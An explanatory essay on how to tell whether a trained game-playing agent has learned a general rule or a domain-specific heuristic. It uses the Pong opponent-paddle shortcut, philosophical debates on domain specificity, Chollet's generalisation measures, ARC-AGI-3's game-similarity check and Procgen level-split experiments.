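# Telling General Rules from Domain-Specific Heuristics in a Learned Agent's Strategy

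## What general rules and domain-specific heuristics are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, such as a video game, a board game or a simulated robot arm, and chooses actions in it. The environment has states, actions the agent can take, dynamics (what each action leads to) and a goal. The agent's policy is its mapping from observations to actions.

Many agents acquire their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices followed by more reward become more likely. Over a whole game the algorithm tries to maximise the return,

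r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The return contains no term for the reason behind an action. An agent may pick the right move because of a rule that would serve it in many games, or because of a quirk of the one game it trained on, and the return comes out the same. Anyone who wants to know how the agent will do elsewhere has to find out which.

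A rule here is any regularity in the agent's policy, such as "move up when the ball is above the paddle". It may be spread over millions of numbers in a neural network and not written as a sentence anywhere. A rule's scope is the set of environments in which following it improves results. A domain is a set of environments that someone making a claim treats as one kind, such as "chess" or "Atari games". A general rule is one whose scope extends across the domains named in the claim, while a domain-specific heuristic is a rule of thumb whose scope is limited to all or part of one domain. "Occupy the centre of the board" helps in most games of chess but is no use at poker, whereas "Before acting, consider the opponent's likely reply" helps in both. Whether either rule counts as general depends on which domains the claim names.

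A heuristic can be useful within its domain. The advice about the centre is good if the agent will only ever play chess. Shortcuts are more of a problem. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with success in training but isn't what makes the action right, so a policy that relies on one can fail even in the game it seemed to have mastered.

### Two ways to return a ball

The Atari game Pong is one of the simplest video games, but it contains a shortcut that researchers overlooked for years. The agent moves a paddle up and down on the right side of the screen, and a program built into the game moves one on the left. A side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins, so the agent's final margin lies between −21 and +21.

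An obvious policy is to keep the paddle level with the ball. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a sound policy needs only the positions of the ball and the agent's own paddle, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed. But that fixed behaviour also makes a second policy possible. The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its paddle stays at nearly the ball's height. An agent can ignore the ball, keep its paddle level with the opponent's, and still be in the right place when the ball arrives.

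Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found trained agents doing this. They built agents whose decisions pass through quantities with ordinary names (the "concept bottleneck" of the title). The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The next computes relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from those relations, and another algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In Pong, the path through the tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball.

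The team then measured how well the height of the opponent's paddle predicts the height of the ball. They let an agent making random moves play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%. They suggest that training might favour the paddle over the ball because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes the paddle the steadier signal.

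In ordinary Pong, the agent with access to the opponent's position averaged 17.2. A second version, whose inputs left out the opponent, colours and a few other features the team thought irrelevant, averaged 17.5. Scores varied by nearly two points between runs for each version, so the 0.3-point difference is not meaningful. A conventional deep network working from pixels scored 16.4, and the human reference score is 14.6. The second version does as well as the first because it can win points with steep shots that the opponent fails to reach, and it can play them without knowing where the opponent is.

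### Why the score does not separate them

A score averages over the states that the agent meets while playing, so two policies that choose the same action in all of those states get the same score, even if they would act differently in other states. In Pong the agreement is not quite perfect, because the opponent follows the ball with a small delay. But the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can still hit the ball when its estimate of the ball's position is slightly late.

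More play in the same environment does not help either. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, give a clean example from a different kind of game. Suppose an agent has watched a box slide and stop several times, and every wall it has seen so far stands at column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit the record exactly. They disagree only about a wall somewhere else, and the record has no such wall in it. Put in terms of probability, each rule predicts the observed history H with certainty, so the history cancels out of the comparison:

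p(wall rule | H) / p(column rule | H) = p(wall rule) / p(column rule)

Any preference one had between the two rules beforehand is unchanged afterwards. Preferring the shorter rule is a common tie-breaker, and Zhao and colleagues use it, but which rule is shorter depends on the vocabulary. In a language of pixel columns, the column rule may well be shorter. Zhao and colleagues also point out that an agent's own choices can prevent it from correcting a wrong rule. If plans based on the rule never lead to a state where it predicts wrongly, the agent never sees a counterexample. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle in the standard game is in much the same position, because the standard opponent always chases the ball.

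### Why a map of the agent's attention does not separate them

One might try to tell a general rule from a heuristic with an importance map, which shows roughly which regions of the screen matter most to the agent's chosen action. Delfosse and colleagues report that the maps for conventional Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles. To a human viewer this looks like good play, in which the agent takes account of everything relevant, presumably to send the ball past the opponent.

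That reading goes wrong because the map shows which locations the agent uses but not how it uses them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's vertical position. The map would highlight the same paddle whether the policy used it to find the ball or to aim.

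The maps can still be useful. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained on versions of Pong with one or two balls. In 100 controlled trials, the agents interacted most with whichever ball had received the most attention in their maps. The map could discriminate between the two hypotheses there because they predicted attention in different places, whereas in ordinary Pong they predict it in the same places.

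Changing the game did separate the two policies. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but left it in play, both the conventional networks and the original concept-bottleneck agents fell to about the level of random moves. The version trained without the opponent's position kept playing, so the altered game was still playable. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the dependence on the opponent by keeping it visible but making it stand still after returning the ball. The hidden-opponent test alone could not rule out that a network trained on images with two paddles might fail on an image with one simply because the image is unlike those it was trained on.

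The distinction matters to anyone relying on an agent because a score in one version of a game may not predict performance in another. A score of 17 in standard Atari Pong predicts more scores of about 17 in that game. If the opponent changes, the score is still informative for the ball-tracking policy but predicts almost nothing for the paddle-tracking policy. Even the ball-tracking policy's rule, "stay at the ball's height", is useless in Breakout, where the paddle moves sideways. The rule "get the paddle to where the ball will cross its line" works in both games.

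### Three things that people call general

People in this field often mean different things when they claim generality. Some mean the training algorithm, others the trained network, and others a strategy that someone could write down. Evidence that one of these is general is only weak evidence that the others are. Blüml and colleagues distinguish the goal of a single algorithm that works on many tasks from that of trained agents that cope with variations of their own task, and their work concerns only the second.

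The reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3 shows how much general rules and domain-specific heuristics can differ. It has three neural networks: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates how good those results are, and an actor that chooses actions and trains on the world model's predictions. Engineers usually have to retune the settings of such algorithms for each new kind of problem. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran DreamerV3 with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control and Minecraft. It outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular domains.

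Much of the engineering that makes this possible deals with the sizes of numbers. One game hands out points in ones and another in thousands, and a setting that suits the first can wreck training on the second. DreamerV3 therefore compresses numerical inputs with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

and predicts rewards on a scale with the same spacing. Small numbers pass through almost unchanged, while 21 becomes about 3.1 and 10,000 about 9.2. This is real generality, but it is generality in how to learn. The function has nothing to do with balls, walls or opponents. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the area, note that DreamerV3 learns separate models and policies for its tasks. The network that collects diamonds in Minecraft has never had to return a ball. An earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, by Hafner, Pasukonis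 and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, lists a single world model across domains among the things left for future research.

So one algorithm's success on 150 tasks doesn't show whether any of the resulting policies would still work if its own task changed slightly. A high score also doesn't show that the agent has an accurate model of its game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports tests of five agents that, like DreamerV3, train on a learned model's predictions. The world models, when frozen and tested directly, lagged well behind the agents' play in Pong and across much of a 26-game Atari benchmark.

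A network's weights, the numbers set by training, can also carry over between games. The survey by Luo and colleagues gives several examples. Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained one network on 41 Atari games, then trained it further on five others to see whether the earlier learning helped. More recent systems such as SIMA 2, which follows language instructions, and NitroGen, which does not, each use one policy across large collections of commercial games. Luo and colleagues rightly treat transfer to an unseen game as an additional test, because a large enough network could in principle hold 41 separate sets of heuristics in the same weights, one for each game, without learning a common rule.

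Finally, a strategy can exist as code or text outside any network's weights. In *Memento 3*, a large language model with fixed weights watches a game, writes a rulebook in plain English about how the game works, and compiles the rulebook into a program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction fails, the model revises the rulebook or the program. In Pong, the resulting controller won all three test games 21 to 0 without consulting the language model during play, so the winning strategy is in the program. When the same language model chose each move directly, with no rulebook, it lost by 19 points, close to the random player's −20.7.

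The system also shows that the three senses can differ within one piece of work. The language model is the same from game to game. The cycle of observing, writing and checking also carries over. Zhao and colleagues used it to clear all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, although for Pong they had to replace the part that turns predictions into actions. The rulebooks do not carry over in the same way, because each describes how one game works.

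A person can read a written strategy, but a readable rule can be as narrow as a hidden one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a Pong policy as an explicit polynomial whose terms include the opponent's coordinates. The *Memento 3* controller also estimates the movement of both the opponent and the ball, and its rulebook became more specific to Pong as it improved. The first version sorted bounces off the paddle into four bands, which ruled out a horizontal return. When one occurred, the model switched to a simple formula in which the ball's deflection depends on its distance from the paddle's centre. Further bounces showed that the formula overestimated the ball's vertical speed, so the model replaced it with an asymmetric table of bands that caps that speed. The table fits Pong better than the formula did, but it is hard to think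 of another game where it would be useful.

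## Deciding what counts as one domain before testing

Whether the ball-tracking rule from Pong counts as general depends on whether the domain is Pong, games with a paddle and a ball, or all Atari games. The tester has to choose the domain, preferably before seeing the results, because observing more of the agent's play can't determine it. A tester who chooses afterwards can nearly always make the agent look good by drawing the boundary just past the last game it won, or look bad by extending the boundary to include a game it lost.

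If the domain were every possible environment, no strategy would count as general. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, bases this point on the No Free Lunch theorem. Averaged over every possible problem, with equal weight on each, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well, so one that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others. Human ability is also uneven. People can find a close to shortest tour through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest tour, they do worse than a simple method that always moves to the farthest point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only over the sorts of task that people deal with, and that any claim of generality has to name such a range.

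### Problems inside problems

Cognitive scientists ran into the same difficulty when arguing about the human mind. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve one problem that affected our ancestors' reproduction. Identifying the specialised mechanisms requires deciding what counts as one problem, which is difficult because problems can contain smaller problems.

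Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, discuss an example from the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who named this the grain problem. Choosing a mate might be one problem, or it might be several, such as choosing someone likely to have children and choosing someone likely to be a good parent. Choosing someone likely to have children splits again, into judging youth, health and status. If no level of description is more correct than the others, then a mechanism that handles all of mate choice is specific at one level, because it does nothing else, and general at the level below, because it handles several problems there.

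Tasks in games nest in the same way. Returning the ball in Pong involves predicting where the ball will cross the paddle's line and getting the paddle there in time. Returning the ball is one part of winning at Pong, which is part of doing well on a collection of Atari games.

Sterelny and Griffiths suggested that if a single device in the head guides everything to do with mate choice, we have a reason to treat mate choice as a single problem. Atkinson and Wheeler reply that devices contain smaller devices, just as problems contain smaller problems. They quote the biologist Richard Lewontin, who asked whether the unit in evolution is the leg, the foot or a single toe. One could ask the same about a neural network, one of its layers, or a few units within a layer, so examining an agent's internals doesn't automatically show where its domain ends.

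If a tester lets the mechanism define the problem and draws the domain around whatever the agent can handle, the agent is bound to turn out general across it. Atkinson and Wheeler discuss an independence criterion that would rule this out: one must be able to specify the problem without mentioning the trait that is supposed to solve it. They think Darwinian explanation can do without the criterion, because organisms transform their environments as they adapt to them. But a test of generality needs it, so the tester must be able to describe the domain to someone who has never heard of the agent.

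In *Domains, Brains and Evolution* (2001), Wheeler and Atkinson say that a crab's hard shell can be described about equally well as a general-purpose or a special-purpose defence. The shell protects the crab from predators that use pincers and from predators that crush. If each method of attack is a separate problem, the shell is general-purpose. If all of them together make up one problem, breaking into crabs, it is special-purpose.

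From cases like this, Atkinson and Wheeler (2004) conclude in *The grain of domains* that there is no "principled and robust distinction" between domain-specific and domain-general features of the mind. They add that evolutionary psychologists can and do live with this problem. As the 2001 chapter explains, once people agree on a level of description, a given mechanism is either domain-specific or domain-general, but that classification may not hold at another level. The crab's chance of surviving a pincer attack doesn't depend on how anyone describes its shell, and an agent's score in each game doesn't depend on whether its strategy is called general. Only the label "general" depends on the level of description, which a tester can fix in advance.

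### What "specific to a domain" can mean

Wheeler and Atkinson find at least five meanings of "domain" in a standard definition from psychology: the information a mechanism takes in, the mechanism itself, the information it passes on, the resulting behaviour, and the problem to be solved. They settle on the problem. Under their definition, Pong is the same domain whether an agent receives it as images or as a list of coordinates. An agent that plays well from coordinates but fails with images has therefore failed to cope with a change of format within one domain, whereas defining domains by input would make this a failure to generalise to a second domain.

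Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, are more optimistic about the concept. They take a domain to be a subject matter, the thing that a mechanism is about. They agree that domains have no natural boundaries. Tools, unlike a collection of cows, shoelaces and exoplanets, form a domain because human minds treat them as a kind.

On their account, a mechanism can be specific to a domain in its inputs, its processing or its outputs, and any one of these is enough. They mention a mechanism for detecting cheats that the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed. Its inputs could concern money, a place at a good school or the use of someone's car, but it is still specific because it only works out whether a person was entitled to a benefit. The variety of an agent's inputs is therefore not enough to show that its strategy is general.

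Margolis and Laurence also distinguish the range of subjects a mechanism deals with from the range of operations it can perform. A routine for finding the shortest path performs one operation, but it works in any game with a map.

Their most helpful point for testing is that a mechanism's generality depends on how many distinct domains it deals with, especially if they are unlike each other, rather than on how many things a domain contains. A mechanism that deals only with the natural numbers has an infinite domain, yet it is as specialised as a mechanism can be. Similarly, a mechanism for learning about animals wouldn't become more general if more species existed. By this reasoning, success in a million computer-generated mazes is strong evidence that an agent is reliable in mazes but very little evidence about anything else.

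The account is less helpful for deciding where one domain ends and another begins. Margolis and Laurence compare two imaginary mechanisms that both respond to number, length and duration. One lumps the three together as "magnitude" and so has one domain, which makes it more domain-specific than the other, which keeps them apart and has three. By the same reasoning, an agent with a single rule for every ball game would seem more domain-specific than an agent that recognises which of 41 ball games it is playing and treats each in its own way. Yet most people would expect the single rule to work better in a forty-second game.

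Margolis and Laurence could reply that the second agent contains 41 specialised mechanisms, but whether to count one mechanism or 41 is the toes-and-legs version of the grain problem again. I don't think the clash refutes them, because they want to know what kinds of thing a mind is built to think about, while a tester wants to know how widely a rule applies. A tester can still follow their advice to count kinds rather than instances, as long as these are kinds of environment and don't depend on how the agent represents them.

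### Scope, priors and experience

Even when the domain is agreed, a good score can mean different things depending on how much help the agent had. Chollet's framework is mostly about this. He points out that developers can raise an agent's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying training data. His extreme example is a table that stores a response for every situation met so far. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still generalise only as far as its fixed measure of similarity allowed.

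Chollet therefore wants an evaluation to specify a system's scope, priors and experience. The system's scope is the set of tasks it can learn to perform well enough, given suitable training. This is broader than the scope of a single rule because it covers everything the system could learn. Its priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and its experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

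He defines priors and experience in terms of program length. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let H(S) be its length. Let H(S | system) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when the untrained system is available for free. Then

priors = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S)

If S is 100 lines long and the untrained system leaves only 40 lines to write, the priors are 0.6. For experience, Chollet adds up how much each step of training shortens the part still to be written, and again divides by H(S). His measure of intelligence then has, for each task, roughly the form

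skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

which he weights by the value placed on the task and averages over the scope. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that one would still have to write after finding the shortest program that does best in training.

A small example from Chollet shows why that fraction can be above zero. Suppose the training data consist of two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short program that fits them is "true if x is above zero". The test point is −0.1 and its label is true, so the short program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example counts against preferring the shorter of two rules that fit the record equally well, though one could as easily pick a test point on which the short rule is correct and the longer one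 is not.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. I think the formula's practical use is as a reminder that two agents with equal scores on the same held-out games don't deserve equal credit if one of them began with most of the answer.

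He also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations also new to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer studies ten games and writes a strategy for each into an agent's code. All ten count as new by the system-centric standard because the agent has never trained on them, even though the engineer has already worked out how to play them. The developer-aware standard treats the engineer as part of the system, so only a game new to both the engineer and the agent would test generalisation.

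Chollet also grades generalisation by distance. Local generalisation copes with new examples from a familiar distribution, such as fresh levels of a game the agent has trained on. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen; he mentions a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. These grades are handy for stating a claim, but they inherit the grain problem, since they rely on knowing when two tasks are "related". For that, Chollet suggests a measure of the difficulty of going from one task to another:

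difficulty of going from task 1 to task 2 = H(S₂ | S₁) / H(S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the shortest adequate solutions to the two tasks. It is the share of the second solution that remains to be written by someone who already has the first.

### A test for games that are too alike

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a related measure that is cruder but usable. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games for its benchmark and wanted each to differ from the others and from existing video games. To compare two games, its developers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two independent solutions, they considered the games probably too alike.

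Write A and B for the lengths of the two separate solutions and J for the length of the joint program. The games are too alike if

J ≤ (A + B) / 2

so the joint program must be no longer than the average of the two solutions. That is a demanding condition. Take two invented games whose solutions are 100 lines each and have 70 lines in common. A joint program needs the 70 shared lines and 30 particular to each game, which makes 130. Compared with 200 lines for the separate solutions, this is only 35% shorter, so the games count as distinct. Chollet's measure for the same pair is 30/100, or 0.3, meaning that someone who has solved one game has already written 70% of the solution to the other.

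The table gives some other invented cases. It ignores the few lines that a joint program might need to tell the games apart.

| Solution A | Solution B | Shared lines | Joint program | Saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 130 | 35% | distinct |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 49.5% | distinct |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 41% | distinct |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% | too alike |

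In the third case, the check counts the two games as distinct even though the solution to the longer one contains the entire solution to the shorter one. Chollet's measure does better here because it depends on which game comes first. The difficulty is about zero going from the longer game to the shorter one and 0.3 going the other way.

The check is lenient because a program that solves both games also solves each of them. If A and B are the shortest possible solutions, J can't be shorter than the longer of the two. Its length can equal their average only if A and B are the same length and one program of that length solves both games. When applied to the shortest programs, the check therefore catches only games that share a solution.

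Real solutions are seldom the shortest possible, so the check can rule out more pairs in practice. Suppose two programmers each write 100 lines for their own game, and a third finds an 80-line search program that solves both. The saving is 60%, so the games fail the check. But this result depends on someone finding the 80-line program, which would have been a better solution to either game alone. A pair that fails is probably too similar, but a pair may pass only because nobody has found a short program that solves both. The foundation's wording allows for this, because it supports a conclusion only when a short joint program exists.

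The result also depends on the programming language and its libraries. Suppose the 70 shared lines in the first example become part of a standard library. Each solution shrinks to 31 lines, one to load the library and 30 for the game. The joint program has 61 lines, compared with 62 for the two separate solutions, so the saving falls from 35% to under 2% even though the games have not changed. A more powerful library can have the opposite effect. If one function could explore an unfamiliar game and search for its goal, the same single line might solve both games. The joint program would then have one line instead of two, a saving of 50%, and the games would count as too alike.

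Theory offers only limited protection from this. Chollet notes that the length of the shortest program is the same in any universal language only up to a constant, which reflects the code needed to translate between languages and can easily exceed 100 lines. That is negligible for enormous programs but enough to decide comparisons between small ones. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) handles this by describing policies in one small language and compressing each program to estimate its complexity. Anyone using the ARC-AGI-3 check could likewise fix the language, the permitted libraries and the unit of length before writing any solutions. The lengths would still depend on those choices, but two testers could get the same numbers.

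Other researchers have proposed ways to measure how far apart two environments are. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) builds on Chollet's definitions and measures how much the solution program for the old environment must be edited to work in the new one. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) compares the sequences of actions that succeed before and after a change, which doesn't require solution programs, and treats a change as harder if it leaves fewer successful sequences.

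Comparing actions avoids the choice of programming language but can give odd results. Suppose the only way to solve a corridor is to press "right" five times. If the tester swaps the two keys, the only solution is to press "left" five times. Every action has changed, so the two solutions are as far apart as possible by this measure, even though a program would need only one edited line. Whether the swap creates a new environment or a trivial variant depends on whether the claim is about the agent's movements or its grasp of the game, which the tester also has to decide.

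The foundation draws the boundaries of a domain differently for different purposes. It requires its games to be distinct from one another so that it can weed out duplicates, and for that check it treats each game as its own domain. But the benchmark's headline claim is about intelligence beyond ARC-AGI-3, so for that claim all 135 games form a single domain, and the foundation describes an agent prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general as overfitted to it.

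### What to write down before the test

Suppose a team believes that its agent, trained on Pong, has learned a general rule for returning a ball. Before testing the agent, the team should write down the class of environments that the claim covers. "Games in which the agent slides one paddle along a straight line and is penalised when a ball gets past it" is specific enough for an outsider to decide that Breakout belongs and pinball does not, whereas "ball games" is too vague. Ideally, an outsider would also pick the test games. The team should also state what it will count as one piece of evidence. Ten games played 100 times each provide ten pieces of evidence about breadth, however precisely the 1,000 runs measure the agent's average in each game. If the team expects success in the test games to predict success elsewhere, it needs evidence for that too. Chollet asks benchmark makers to establish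 this connection statistically.

The team then lists what varies within the class and what stays fixed. They might vary the opponent, the direction the paddle slides, the ball's speed and the colours, but always keep one visible ball. The important variations are those where the suspected heuristic and the general rule lead to different actions, so the class should include some opponents that don't chase the ball.

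The team also has to state what knowledge the test presupposes. The ARC Prize Foundation's list for its games is a good model. Players may need to understand that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They never need letters, numerals, pictures of keys or the convention that green means "go". For the Pong agent, the team would state whether the agent receives images or object positions, how long it trained, which games its developers had looked at, and whether it may practise in the new games. An agent that has never moved a paddle sideways might need a few minutes to learn what each button does, and the team should decide beforehand whether that learning is part of the test.

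Finally, the team should say what result would refute the claim, such as the agent doing no better than random play in more than two of the ten games. Any such threshold involves judgement (Chollet calls his own threshold for solving a task subjective), but without one the team could always argue that a poor result was good enough. If the agent then fails in every game with a paddle that moves sideways, the team will be tempted to say that the claim was only ever about paddles that move up and down. That narrower claim may well be true, but the team arrived at it by looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new games.

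## Testing on unseen levels of the same game

The easiest claim of generality to test is the narrow claim that an agent can play a whole game and not just the levels it practised on. Many games suit this test because a program generates their levels. The program turns a number, called the seed, into a layout with walls, enemies and colours in particular places. The same seed always produces the same level. A generator may accept billions of seeds, so a tester won't run out of levels the agent hasn't seen.

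Suppose a team trains an agent on the 200 levels generated from seeds 0 to 199 and keeps all other seeds for the test. After training, the team freezes the policy so that the agent can't learn from the test, and runs several hundred episodes (attempts at a level) on the training levels and several hundred on unseen ones. The score on the unseen levels measures zero-shot transfer, which means performance in a new environment with no further training there. The agent's average score will drop on the unseen levels if it memorised what to do on each training level, but the two averages should be close if it learned something that holds across the game's levels.

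Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tests with a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The contextual version is a family of these environments, one for each value of a context c. In a game with generated levels, c is the seed. In full, the family is

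M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c))

where S′ is the set of underlying states, A the actions, O the observations and C the contexts. R gives the reward, T gives the chances of each next state, and φ turns a state and a context into what the agent observes. The environment draws a context with probability p(c), then a starting state with probability p(s′|c). The context can affect everything except the set of available actions, but it can't change during an episode.

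A test needs a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. If Return(π, C) is the average return of policy π over contexts drawn from C, the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = Return(π, C_train) − Return(π, C_test)

A report needs to include both an agent's test score and the gap between its training and test scores. For example, in a game with a maximum score of 10, agent A might average 9 on the training levels and 6 on the test levels, while agent B averages 5 on both. B has the smaller gap (0 against 3), but A is better at levels that neither has seen, so a reader who saw only the gaps would pick the weaker player. The test scores alone wouldn't show that A scores a third lower on the test levels than on the training levels.

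Kirk and colleagues recommend using the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. They see a case for B when avoiding a drop in performance after training matters more than getting the highest performance possible. But they point out that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. If random play scores 5 in the invented game, B has learned nothing useful, and A's lead over random play shrinks from 4 points on the training levels to 1 on the test levels.

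### How many levels are enough

Researchers at OpenAI built a game called CoinRun to study this. The player starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had. The team ran the experiment with a shallow image-processing network and again with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

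| Training levels | Shallow: training | Shallow: test | Gap | Deep: training | Deep: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all the levels they had trained on but only two-thirds of new ones. The deep network's gap between training and new levels fell below 2 points with 4,000 training levels, while the shallow network needed 16,000. The gap is misleading by itself because it also shrinks when a network gets worse at its training levels. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the shallow network's gap shrank by 31 points, of which 21 came from better play on new levels and 10 from worse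 play on training levels.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues tested, an agent trained on 4,000 mazes still had a gap of 15 points, and the gap didn't fall below 1 point until the agent was trained on 64,000.

OpenAI then extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels.

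They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, which is roughly how Atari games work. An agent moved to the next level when it completed one, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for routine comparisons, about the number at which generalisation starts to appear, or 200 in the easy mode. Researchers still use the 200-level version, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

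### Comparing the gap with random play

Small gaps that come with poor scores are still a problem. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and measured how well random play did on the same levels. The training runs were small, so the scores are mostly lower than longer training would produce. In CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, the average gap was only 0.02, but the agents reached the coin on about 57% of unseen levels (a score of 5.72), compared with 33% for random play. Judged by the gap alone, they generalised far better than the 2018 deep network with 500 training levels, which had a gap of 19 percentage points but solved 80% of unseen levels (in an earlier version of the game).

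In Heist, a maze game with locked doors, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On unseen levels they scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15. The agents had clearly learned something, but it gave them no measurable benefit on new levels. Small training runs probably don't fully explain this result. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Heist and Maze as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and says that for years methods did little better than a random walk on them.

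The score can also depend on how the tester turns the policy into actions. A policy network usually gives a probability for each action, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In a digging game called Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top choice may repeat a failing move forever, whereas sampling would eventually get it unstuck. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

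Researchers often don't examine this choice. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on unseen levels. All eleven drew actions from the policy's probabilities, at least for the type of agent at issue here, but nine did so without explicitly setting this in the evaluation code. Results can also depend on which levels are drawn for the test. When Keshari compared two network designs on unseen heist levels, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels. A tester who drew only one set could have reported either a significant difference or none. It's worth fixing the test seeds, the method of choosing actions and the statistical test in advance, then measuring random play on both the training and unseen levels.

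### Random splits and splits along a feature

Splitting levels by seed divides them at random. The same generator makes both sets, so they differ only by chance. This is a good way to check whether an agent has memorised levels, but the tester can't choose what else it checks. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weakness of benchmarks that offer only seeds, and recommend generators that also let the tester set particular features of the levels.

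Kirk and colleagues give an example with two features, friction and gravity. In training, one feature varies from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range, which they expect to be harder. They expect the most difficulty when the new value cannot be ranked against the training values, as with a new kind of object.

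A new seed doesn't guarantee a new situation. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a test state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training levels could have led to it. They trained agents from 40 starting positions in a small world of four connected rooms, then built two test sets. In the first, only the agent's position and the direction it faced were new, so it could have reached every test state during training. In the second, the doorways were also in new places, and because the agent can't move doorways, those states were unreachable. An agent that memorised the right action for every reachable state would get a perfect score on the first set without generalising.

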